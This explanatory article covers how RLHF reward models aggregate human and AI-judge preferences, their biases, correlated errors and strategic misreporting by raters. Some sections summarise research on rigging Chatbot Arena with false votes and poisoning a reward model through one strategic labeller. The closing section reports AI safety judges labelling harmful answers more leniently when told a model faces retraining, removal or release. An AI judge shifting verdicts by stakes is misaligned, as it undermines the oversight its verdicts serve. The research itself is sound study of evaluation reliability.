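Developers who use RLHF usually pool comparisons from many raters and fit a single reward model to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that such a model orders items by their Borda count, which they define as an item's average probability of beating another item. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, including who the rater is, which criterion they applied, and any momentary error. Noise and differences in taste therefore have the same effect on the model.

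The result holds because, at the best fit, the model's predicted share of wins for each item matches the item's actual share. The predicted share rises with the item's score, so an item with more wins must have a higher score. A small penalty that keeps the scores finite doesn't change the order. In the earlier example with five raters, B wins 12 of its 15 comparisons and A wins 11. A reward model trained on all the comparisons would score B highest, even though a majority prefers A to each of the other answers.

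The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs sampled uniformly at random, and a model free to give any item any score. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that these conditions often fail, for instance because some projects compare long or controversial answers more often than others. The choice of pairs can change the winner. If the five raters had compared only A and B, A would have come first. Limits on the scores a model can give can also change the ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Xiao and colleagues cite it for the finding that such a model can rank A below B even when every rater prefers A. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that produces fewer such violations than the standard fit.

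A Borda count also largely ignores how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose this information reduces the benefit to 80% of users by one unit each and gives the other 20% ten units each. It raises the average benefit by 1.2 units but wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model gives it a low score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Borda order does match the order by average benefit when the differences between raters behave like independent random errors with the same distribution for every item. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that follows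 average benefit may cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a public Anthropic dataset, in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time. A model trained on helpfulness did so 52.4% of the time, and a standard model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time. The researchers propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer and ranking answers by the bottom of the range. This reduced the 25.1% rate to 20.3% in one version and 13.4% in another. On ordinary prompts, both versions picked the more helpful answer about 66% of the time, compared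 with 68% for the standard model.

Xiao and colleagues get a different voting rule by replacing the labels from raters who judged the same pair with a single majority label before training. An item's share of wins is then the share of rivals it beats by majority, so the reasoning that gave a Borda count now gives the Copeland rule. In the five-rater example, A would win all three of its pairs and receive the highest score. The proof requires every rater's preference on every pair and a model that can give any item any score. Under those conditions, an item that beats each of the others by majority always comes first.

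If exactly one rater judges each pair, standard training already uses majority labels. Xiao and colleagues argue that most developers collect data this way, and that this helps explain why RLHF performs well despite violating many principles of voting theory. Their explanation is incomplete because the "majority" on each pair is then one person's opinion. If 60% of users prefer A to B, there is a 40% chance that the only label will favour B. The theorem guarantees that the model follows the recorded labels, which may differ from what most users want. Majority labels also discard the margin, so a 51–49 split counts the same as a unanimous vote.

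### What comparisons alone cannot identify

Some quantities have no effect on comparisons, so no amount of data can determine them. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Xu and colleagues show that the same is true of doubling every score and halving every judge's γ, so insensitive judges facing large differences in quality produce the same data as sharp judges facing small ones. Reversing the sign of every score and every γ also changes nothing, so Xu and colleagues require γ to be positive. The estimates can show that one judge is sharper than another, but not how good either is. Xu and colleagues caution that γ measures how strongly a judge's choices follow the fitted ranking, not whether they are correct.

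This matters most for raters with unusual tastes. Suppose a panel broadly shares one order, but two of its members agree with that order on only half of the pairs. One clicks at random, and the other reads carefully but values different qualities. Both receive a γ near zero, so they have little effect on the fitted ranking. A rater whose order is the exact reverse of the panel's also ends up near zero, because γ can't be negative.

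If the dataset doesn't record who made each comparison, a better model can't separate noise from differences in taste. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no estimator in the broad class that minimises an average loss over the data can reliably recover how much preferences vary between people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) extends the problem to raters who have no preference between two answers but have to pick one. It concludes that a better estimator can't solve the problem and that teams need different data, such as repeat questions to the same person or an option to abstain.

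When the team knows who made each comparison, each rater's internal consistency provides some evidence of how careful they were. A rater who clicked at random through all 36 pairs of nine answers would avoid every cycle only about once in 190,000 attempts, whereas a careful rater with unusual tastes should produce few cycles or none. This check works only if raters judge the pairs separately, because a full ranking contains no cycles even if the rater shuffled it at random. It also cannot show that a consistent dissenter is sincere, since biased or deliberately false answers can be just as consistent.

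## How consistent people and AI models are as raters

A team without an answer key can still measure how often its raters agree with one another and how often each rater gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. Together, these rates show how much of the disagreement is error, but not whether the raters are right.

### Agreement between raters

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can be high by luck, since two people who toss coins over pairs of answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

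κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if they gave each answer as often as they do now but without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings and can count small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones.

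In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, close to the 72.6% among the InstructGPT contractors. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the roughly 50% agreement expected by chance, was only 0.428. It was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348), perhaps because taste matters more in the arts.

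Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test materials and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. One rejection in 400 judgements is too few to tell whether the two would reject the same faulty pairs.

Agreement also depends on what people judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form but 0.33 for similarity of meaning, although two ratings of meaning differed by at most one point 81.5% of the time. By contrast, nine people scored 300 responses in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. A correlation this high is easier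 to reach when the responses differ greatly in quality, so the same people might still disagree about two good answers.

### Separating error from lasting differences

Repeated questions make it possible to divide disagreement into two parts. Suppose two raters choose answer A with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If every choice is independent, then, averaged over many pairs of answers,

disagreement between raters = a rater's disagreement with themselves + average of (p₁ − p₂)²

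If two raters disagree on 30% of pairs, and each changes their answer on 20% when asked again, then 20 of the 30 percentage points are error and 10 come from lasting differences. Those include differences in taste, but also one rater's preference for long answers or a different reading of "helpful". A bias that all raters share adds to neither part. If raters remember their first answers, they will look more consistent than they are, and the estimated share of error will be too small.

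Few datasets measure both how well raters agree with themselves and how well they agree with each other. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports both. Its six most active raters scored some of the same photographs again after five months. Their new scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their earlier ones, while different raters' scores correlated at about 0.67. If these figures are treated as shares of the total variation, they suggest that 67% was shared judgement, 12% was lasting personal difference and 21% was error. Error would then explain nearly two-thirds of the variation that raters did not share. This is a rough estimate, because the most active raters may be unusually careful and people can change their minds in five months.

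*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a rough idea of how consistently people choose between chatbot answers. When participants repeated a comparison, they chose the same side 73.9% of the time if they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". These percentages come from 46 and 29 comparisons, so the gap between them could be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change, so some of the changes were not reversals. Participants judged answers only to their own questions, so no second rater judged the same answers, and their inconsistency can't be compared with disagreement between raters.

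Averages over many people can be stable even when individual ratings are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about where advertising should appear in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertising carried a label and 0.966 when it did not. If r is the correlation between two individuals' ratings, the correlation between the averages of two groups of k people is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.4, this gives 0.87 for groups of 10 and 0.97 for groups of 50. A bias that the raters share affects both halves equally, so it raises the reliability too.

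### When a rater's scores change

Ghafouri and colleagues drew on two existing datasets for evidence that raters often lack a preference. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers in their own conversations, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither dataset systematically repeats questions, so they used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

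The PRISM figures need care because similar prompts can receive different answers that deserve different scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. The researchers also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, a figure that seems to come from a much larger set. In a robustness check on that larger set, the rate was 54% for loosely similar prompts and 55% for identical ones. If the raters' instability were the main cause, identical prompts should have produced steadier scores.

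Ghafouri and colleagues then read the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. They judged that the rater had no preference in 25 cases, had formed one on the spot in 14, had misread the task in four, and had a real but unsettled view in one. In the most striking case, one person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But the 44 cases include only scores that moved by at least 15 points, so they can't show how often people change their scores. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone holding a stable preference about the content, which largely explains why they assigned all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges to "no preference".

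PluriHarms offers a cleaner test because it included three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. These percentages come from only three pairs, so they may not hold for other topics.

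To measure how inconsistent raters affect the results, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of scores within a theme by the variance in random sets of that rater's scores, and treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. Raters with below-median ratios scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the others. This figure is the gap between the two halves, although the researchers describe it as the shift caused by filtering. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by about half as much.

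They also simulated panels of five raters and took majority verdicts on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering flipped 18.6% of the verdicts. In their appendix's counts, 17 prompts flipped when the panels came only from the consistent half of the raters, and 11 flipped when they came only from the inconsistent half. Some prompts near the 50-point threshold would flip with any change of panel, and comparing these results with random halves would show how many.

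The ratio may also penalise raters who distinguish between prompts on the same theme. Under the theme of privacy, a rater might give 10 to a question about protecting personal data and 90 to a request for help with stalking. Those scores vary far more than the scores of someone who gives 90 to every prompt that mentions privacy. This could partly explain why "consistent" raters find more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure would improve a reward model. They found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the ratio, so these traits are little help in identifying "consistent" raters.

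The main objection to treating unstable answers as a lack of preference is that people can have real but weak preferences. Someone who chooses A 80% of the time clearly prefers it, yet would give the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports the same overall rate, so its repeat choices could all reflect real preferences. The noise models used to train reward models assume this kind of rater. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on weak preferences can be defensible, but reply that such a model also treats raters as weakly preferring when they have no preference or when their choice follows the wording or the order of the answers. Asking one question many times could separate a rater who picks A 80% of the time from one who picks it 50% of the time, but people would soon remember their answers.

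### Differences that raters fail to notice

A rater may also have a clear preference but overlook the difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with

log odds of choosing A over B = η + βΔ

Here Δ is how much better A would seem after full consideration, β is how much attention the rater gives to the difference, and η is the effect of anything unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers. Two equally good answers have Δ = 0 and split the votes evenly. Votes also split evenly when one answer contains a serious mistake that nobody has time to find, because β is then close to zero. More votes can't distinguish the two cases, since they only let us estimate the sum η + βΔ. When the differences are small, halving β also quadruples the number of votes needed to find the better answer.

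Raters' uneven attention can make a reward model rank answers wrongly even when most raters choose the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because C's faults are easy to see next to B. On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%. A reward model trained equally on all three pairs ranks answers by this average win rate (their Borda count), so it puts B first.

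If a single set of scores explained people's choices, the log odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero. Xing tested this on 15,001 human votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 74 pairs of models, after dropping ties and rarely compared pairs. A single set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win weakened the evidence (p = 0.06). As Xing acknowledges, pooling votes from people with different tastes or different prompts can also produce nonzero sums, so the result is better evidence against a single scale than for limited attention.

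Xing suggests recording response times to tell close pairs from pairs whose differences the rater overlooked. In one experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices between tilted bars. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target angle and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference. The method may not transfer easily to chatbot answers, because people need much longer to read two answers and Kaufmann and colleagues got poor results with real response times.

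### What happens when an AI judge sees the answers in reverse

To test an AI judge for position effects, researchers show it the same two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. A judge that assesses only the answers' content should pick the same one both times. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran this test on twelve models released between 2024 and 2025, using 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose A, B or a tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

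| Judge (year of release) | Same verdict after the swap | First position wins both times | Second position wins both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 78.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 70.9% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 68.1% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
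| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% |
| Average of all twelve | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% |

Qwen3-32B favours neither position overall but still changes about a third of its verdicts when the order is swapped, mostly between a tie and a winner. Measuring only its average position bias would miss these changes. Mikhailov and colleagues ran each judge once per order, so their figures may include some variation that would occur even without a swap. That variation can be very small. When a Llama model labelled the same 1,000 texts twice in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds was 0.99.

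Position effects can be small. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked five answers at a time. An answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on where it appeared, compared with 20% if position had no effect. The researchers randomised the order for every call, which stops one model's answers from gaining a consistent advantage, although individual verdicts can still depend on the order.

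Position effects also complicate tests for intransitive verdicts. Researchers usually have a judge compare every pair among three answers, then count how often the choices form a cycle. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer it sees, and the pairs appear as A–B, B–C and C–A. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, so a position effect will look like an intransitive preference. Asking about every pair in both orders and keeping only the verdicts that stay the same would fix this, but many triples would be lost. If its changes were independent, a judge as unstable as GPT-4o-mini would give stable verdicts on all three pairs in only about 30% of triples.

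### Preferences for long answers and for a model's own

A judge that often picks the longer answer may not have a length bias, because longer answers may be better. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore compared judges with people on the same pairs. The judges picked the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%, and ten of the twelve judges picked it more often than people did. On overall quality, the gap between judges and people was almost zero when the answers were of similar length, but reached 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Without a human figure for comparison, a judge's rate of picking the longer answer could be too high or too low. An example is the rate in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, where the longer answer won 53.7% of the comparisons implied by the judges' rankings.

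A more controlled test changes the length directly. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) gave judges that handle both images and text a wordier version of an answer with the same meaning. The judges were less robust to this than to a change of order. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used two kinds of edit, one that pads an answer with filler and one that cuts real content from it. All five judges preferred the complete answer to the cut one 88% to 100% of the time. Most leaned towards longer answers in general, but Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. A correction that subtracts a fixed amount for length would therefore make some judges worse.

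Self-preference needs the same care, since a strong model may favour its own answers because they are good. Mikhailov and colleagues took pairs containing an answer from the judge's own model or a related one, and compared the judge's choices with those of people and unrelated judges. Nine of twelve combinations of judge and related model showed self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points, the largest being GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. A judge's model family is therefore a poor guide to which answers it will favour. The effect was strongest for overall quality and naturalness and weakest for safety, where people had called 94.6% of pairs a tie.

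Measuring a judge's self-preference requires comparisons that include answers from its own model family. *Judging the Judges* began with 50 pairs, each with one Gemini answer and one Claude answer. These pairs can reveal self-preference in Gemini and Claude judges, but not in a Llama judge, because neither answer came from a Llama model. The paper then added 100 pairs that covered all five judges' families.

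### Why ten judges can be worth three or four

Averaging over several judges is a natural remedy for such faults, but it works well only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of n judges has the same error variance v, and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, then

variance of their average error = (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If each judge errs on 20% of pairs, then v = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the average of ten independent judges has a variance of 0.016. With a correlation of ρ = 0.21, the variance rises to 0.016 × (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 0.046. The ten judges are then equivalent to about 0.16 / 0.046 ≈ 3.5 independent ones. In general, n correlated judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number is always below 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

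*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 between ten AI judges on 1,133 pairs from a test set for reward models. The ten judges were five small open models from 2024, each with two styles of prompt. Hossain and colleagues also tested three 2026 models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% for three equally accurate judges whose errors were independent. On a second dataset, about safety, the three models were right 71% of the time on average and their majority was right 68% of the time.

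Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). Errors were much less correlated between frontier models and the small open models (0.07), and adding five of the small models to six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority of the three frontier models. The effective number measures how precisely a panel's average error is known, and a less accurate panel can have a higher effective number.

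Mikhailov and colleagues found a similar pattern in their best five judges, which agreed with one another (κ = 0.46) more than with people (κ = 0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave a different one. In more than half of those cases, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. The five judges' majority vote did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. *PRIMEAPE* has only one person's label for each pair, though a second person reviewed it. If that label is mistaken, every judge that got the pair right looks wrong. Mistaken labels probably explain only a little of the correlation between judges, because when Hossain and colleagues flipped between 1% and 10% of their own reference labels, the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

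### People and AI judges on the same questions

A panel of AI judges can also be compared directly with people. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used questions about whether one statement follows from another or which explanation is more plausible. Each question has many human answers, which show how opinion divides, for example 60% for one label, 30% for another and 10% for a third. They found that between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset, would reproduce that division as accurately as 32 AI judges, and they estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above four. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine judges from seven model families, with almost no benefit beyond the fifth. These results show that a large panel can still represent the range of human opinion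 badly, although the questions were not about preferences.

Li and colleagues also found that the most accurate judges don't necessarily make the most accurate panel. They took the top five or seven judges and replaced at most two with judges ranked 15th or lower. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the top judges had made many of the same mistakes and the replacements made the panel's errors more varied.

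*TaP* (2025) compares the preferences of people and language models on 300 pairs of answers. Two people agreed almost 80% of the time, a person and a model agreed about as often and in one case 90% of the time, and two models agreed more than 90% of the time. These figures support the claim that a model can match a person about as well as another person does, which is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that the models reliably reflect human preferences. The models may agree with each other more often only because they make the same errors.

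AI judges do worse when the preference depends on who is asking. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared answers that used personal information about them with answers that did not. An AI judge given the same information predicted their clear preferences 59.6% of the time. AI evaluators also chose the personalised answer far more often than the participants did. Participants repeated their own clear choices 73.9% of the time, so their inconsistency explains only part of the judge's disagreement with them.

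Asking a judge for its reasons is not a reliable check either. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read judges' explanations without seeing the answers and say which verdict each explanation supported. When the judge's verdict differed from the human label, the explanation supported the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the human label 2% of the time. Writing explanations also did not reliably improve the verdicts. It slightly raised the judges' average score when they assessed all five criteria together, mostly by helping the weakest models produce usable answers, but lowered it when they assessed each criterion separately.

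## How raters gain by misreporting, and evidence that they do

A rater who misreports expects to gain something by it, whereas an AI judge that favours long answers gains nothing from doing so. The type of gain the rater expects affects which reports they falsify and how.

| Motive | What the rater wants | What the rater controls |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | A particular result, such as B in first place | The order, scores or votes they submit, and on some platforms the questions too |
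| Easy pay | The fee for as little work as possible | How carefully they read, or whether they read at all |
| Standing | More influence, or access to better-paid tasks | The reports that a platform checks, and what they say about themselves |

A rater who wants easy pay may not have formed a preference to misreport, but still presents a click as a judgement. The motives can also combine, since a rater with higher standing has more power to steer the results.

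### Burying a rival under a Borda count

Suppose three of five raters rank four answers A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. Under a Borda count (3, 2, 1 and 0 points), sincere reports give A 13 points and B 12. One of the two raters who favour B can make B win by reporting B, C, D, A. That rater then gives A no points instead of 2, so A falls to 11 while B stays at 12, although three of the five raters prefer A.

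| Reports | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sincere | 13 | 12 | 5 | 0 | A |
| One B supporter reports B, C, D, A | 11 | 12 | 6 | 1 | B |
| One A supporter also reports A, C, D, B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 2 | A |
| All five put their rival last | 9 | 6 | 10 | 5 | C |

The rater who buries A reports the true order of A and B but falsely ranks C and D above A. Moving A down only one place would produce a tie at 12 points, so the rater needs some idea of how close the contest is. The tactic also backfires if everyone uses it. In the last row, C wins even though every rater prefers both A and B to C.

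The reports in the second row match those from the earlier panel with a sincere B, C, D, A ranking, so the manipulation can't be detected from the rankings alone. Some other rules limit what a rater can gain by burying. Standard reward models are vulnerable to it because they can reproduce a Borda count.

Real voters have used such tactics. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites research that documented successful strategic voting in Kiribati, which uses a Borda count for some elections. Nauru uses a variant that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. People tried the same tactics there, apparently with much less success.

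### Exaggerating under an average

With ratings, a rater can change which answer wins by overstating how strongly they prefer one. On a scale from 1 to 7, suppose three raters give answer A a 6 and answer B a 5, and two give A a 4 and B a 5. A wins with an average of 5.2 against 5.0. If one of the last two reports 1 for A and 7 for B, the averages become 4.6 and 5.4, and B wins. If every rater exaggerates like this, giving 7 to one answer and 1 to the other, comparing the averages amounts to a majority vote, and the ratings no longer show how strongly each rater prefers an answer.

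The larger the panel, the less one rater can change the average. A single rater can move it by at most 1.2 points on a panel of five and 0.06 points on a panel of 100.

A rater may also exaggerate to bring the result closer to what they believe. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, model workers who report the probability that one answer is better than another. The platform then takes a weighted average of the reports. Suppose five workers have equal weight, four report 50%, and the fifth believes 70%. If the fifth reports honestly, the average is 54%, but reporting 100% raises it to 60%, closer to their own belief.

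Raters can exaggerate in pairwise comparisons, even though they can only pick a side, because a reward model estimates strength of preference from how often they choose each answer. A rater who would naturally choose A over B 60% of the time can raise the score difference implied by their choices from about 0.4 to about 2.9 by choosing A 95% of the time. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore define a truthful labeller as one whose choices have the right probabilities. By this definition, a labeller who slightly prefers A but picks it every time is misreporting, even though each choice could have been sincere.

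In one model of strategic labelling, each labeller gets a fixed set of comparisons, controls only how to answer them, and wants the trained system to do well by the labeller's own standards. With one existing training method, a single strategic labeller can provably make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by overstating a preference about a feature that no labeller cares about. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much damage a typical dishonest labeller would do.

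A single rater can influence a reward model's scores for features that other raters ignore. Suppose 40 labellers each judge the same number of pairs in which only one answer mentions a certain brand. If 39 of them don't care about the brand and split evenly, while one always picks the answer that mentions it, that answer wins 51.25% of the time. A reward model would then give the brand a small positive score, about 0.05. The language model could earn this by mentioning the brand whenever doing so didn't lower its score in other ways.

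### False votes on public leaderboards

Arena's voters are volunteers, but developers benefit from a high rank because it brings users, publicity and funding, as Fleisig and colleagues point out. Three studies have estimated how many false votes it would take to change the ranking.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, added false votes to a record of real ones. Raising one model, which had about 20,000 real votes, from second place to first took 696 false votes. Raising another, which had about 48,000, from fifth to first took 3,127. Casting those false votes would take about 45,000 and 206,000 prompts respectively, because the leaderboard pairs models at random and the model being promoted seldom appears.

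A manipulator who also votes on pairs that don't include the favoured model can raise its rank with fewer votes, just as the rater in the Borda example changed the winner by lying about C and D. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that hundreds of false votes could raise a model's rank. In one demonstration the model rose 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by only one.

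Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 false votes to a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Of these models, 23 rose more than ten places, and the largest gain was 20. Gains of two or three places could take fewer than 2,000 false votes, or less than about 2% of the set. Fleisig and colleagues estimate that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. On Arena's main text leaderboard, which has over 5 million votes, 2% would be about 100,000. This is far more than the hundreds in Min and colleagues' simulation, partly because the number needed depends on how close together the scores are. Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a cluster of similar scores were the easiest to move.

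*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model came first. The two models were different versions of GPT-4 and practically tied, so the result is more a reason not to read much into first place than evidence of manipulation.

The three studies show that Arena's ranking was vulnerable to manipulation, but not that anyone had exploited it. None of them involved casting false votes on the live site, and their main estimates assume that manipulators can usually tell which models wrote the anonymous answers. When Huang and colleagues published their work, Arena's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. They already limited how fast people could vote and were adding logins and tests to block bots, which would make manipulation harder.

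Raters can steer a ranking without misreporting, so a method that guarantees honest votes would not prevent all steering. Arena's users write their own prompts, and someone who wants to help a model can ask questions that suit it and then vote honestly on the answers. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, this raised models by up to 15 places.

Careless votes can also distort a leaderboard. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites a finding by Zhao, Rush and Goyal that a model's rank can change by up to five places if 10% of the votes are adversarial or low-quality.

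### Easy pay and good standing

A worker paid 50 cents per comparison earns $10 an hour by spending three minutes on each, and $180 an hour by spending ten seconds. If nobody checks the reports, the worker's only reasons to read the answers are conscience and enjoyment of the task. Payments that depend on the reports can add another reason.

Some workers lie to get access to a task. Hao and Duan cite research that found that a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, falsely claimed the demographics, experience or devices that a task required. These claims can be a serious problem even if few workers make them. If 2% of workers belong to the group a team wants and one in twenty of the rest pretends to, about 71% of those who pass the screening question will be impostors. Their rankings may be sincere, but most of the data will then reflect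 the preferences of people outside the group.

A worker can also avoid the reading by having a language model make the comparison. The data would look human but contain an AI judge's verdicts, including any errors that AI judges share. Checks of agreement or consistency might not reveal this, because people and models often agreed in *TaP* and a model can reliably repeat its answers.

Checks on raters can give them a reason to misreport. Dawid-Skene estimation and the InstructGPT team's screening of contractors, for example, both favour raters who agree with others. A rater who thinks B is better but expects 70% of the others to choose A will look more reliable by reporting A. If everyone in the minority does this, a real 70–30 split appears as complete agreement. The platform would then consider its raters more reliable and wouldn't know that they disagreed.

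Hao and Duan describe a different way to gain influence. They say that weather forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain so that their forecasts count for more in a platform's final prediction. But forecasters would also have reason to exaggerate if their audience minded unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine, so the exaggeration is weak evidence that they are seeking influence.

Conference reviewers may have a more direct interest in the result, because authors often review papers that compete with their own. How much they could gain depends on the share of their competitors' work they review. At a conference that accepts 250 of 1,000 papers, a reviewer who marks down four good papers moves their own up by at most four places. This only helps if their paper would otherwise have ranked between 251st and 254th, as 0.4% of papers do. The temptation is much greater when ten applicants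 for three grants all score one another, because each can mark down every rival.

### Whether AI judges respond to the stakes

An AI judge earns no fee, but its verdict could still depend on what it expects the verdict to cause. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open models: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The judges labelled 1,520 answers safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, making 18,240 judgements in total. The first set mentioned no consequences. The others added either that the evaluated model would be retrained if it scored low, that it would be permanently removed if it scored low, or that it would be released to millions of users if it scored high.

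The largest effect Gupta and colleagues highlight was on subtly harmful answers to prompts from HarmBench, a safety test. The DeepSeek-R1 judge labeled 33.1% of these answers unsafe with no extra message and 23.3% with the message about release. Gupta and colleagues conclude that judges are consistently more lenient when told about the stakes.

Their detailed results are more mixed. They report that judges became more lenient or did not change in 58 of 72 combinations of judge, message, type of answer and dataset. Their tables contain only 56 such cases, 46 more lenient and 10 unchanged, and judges became stricter in the other 16. The share of answers labelled unsafe fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points on HarmBench but only 0.5 points on WildGuard, the other safety dataset in this count. On a third dataset, of ordinary questions, the judges tended to label refusals unsafe more often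 after the messages.

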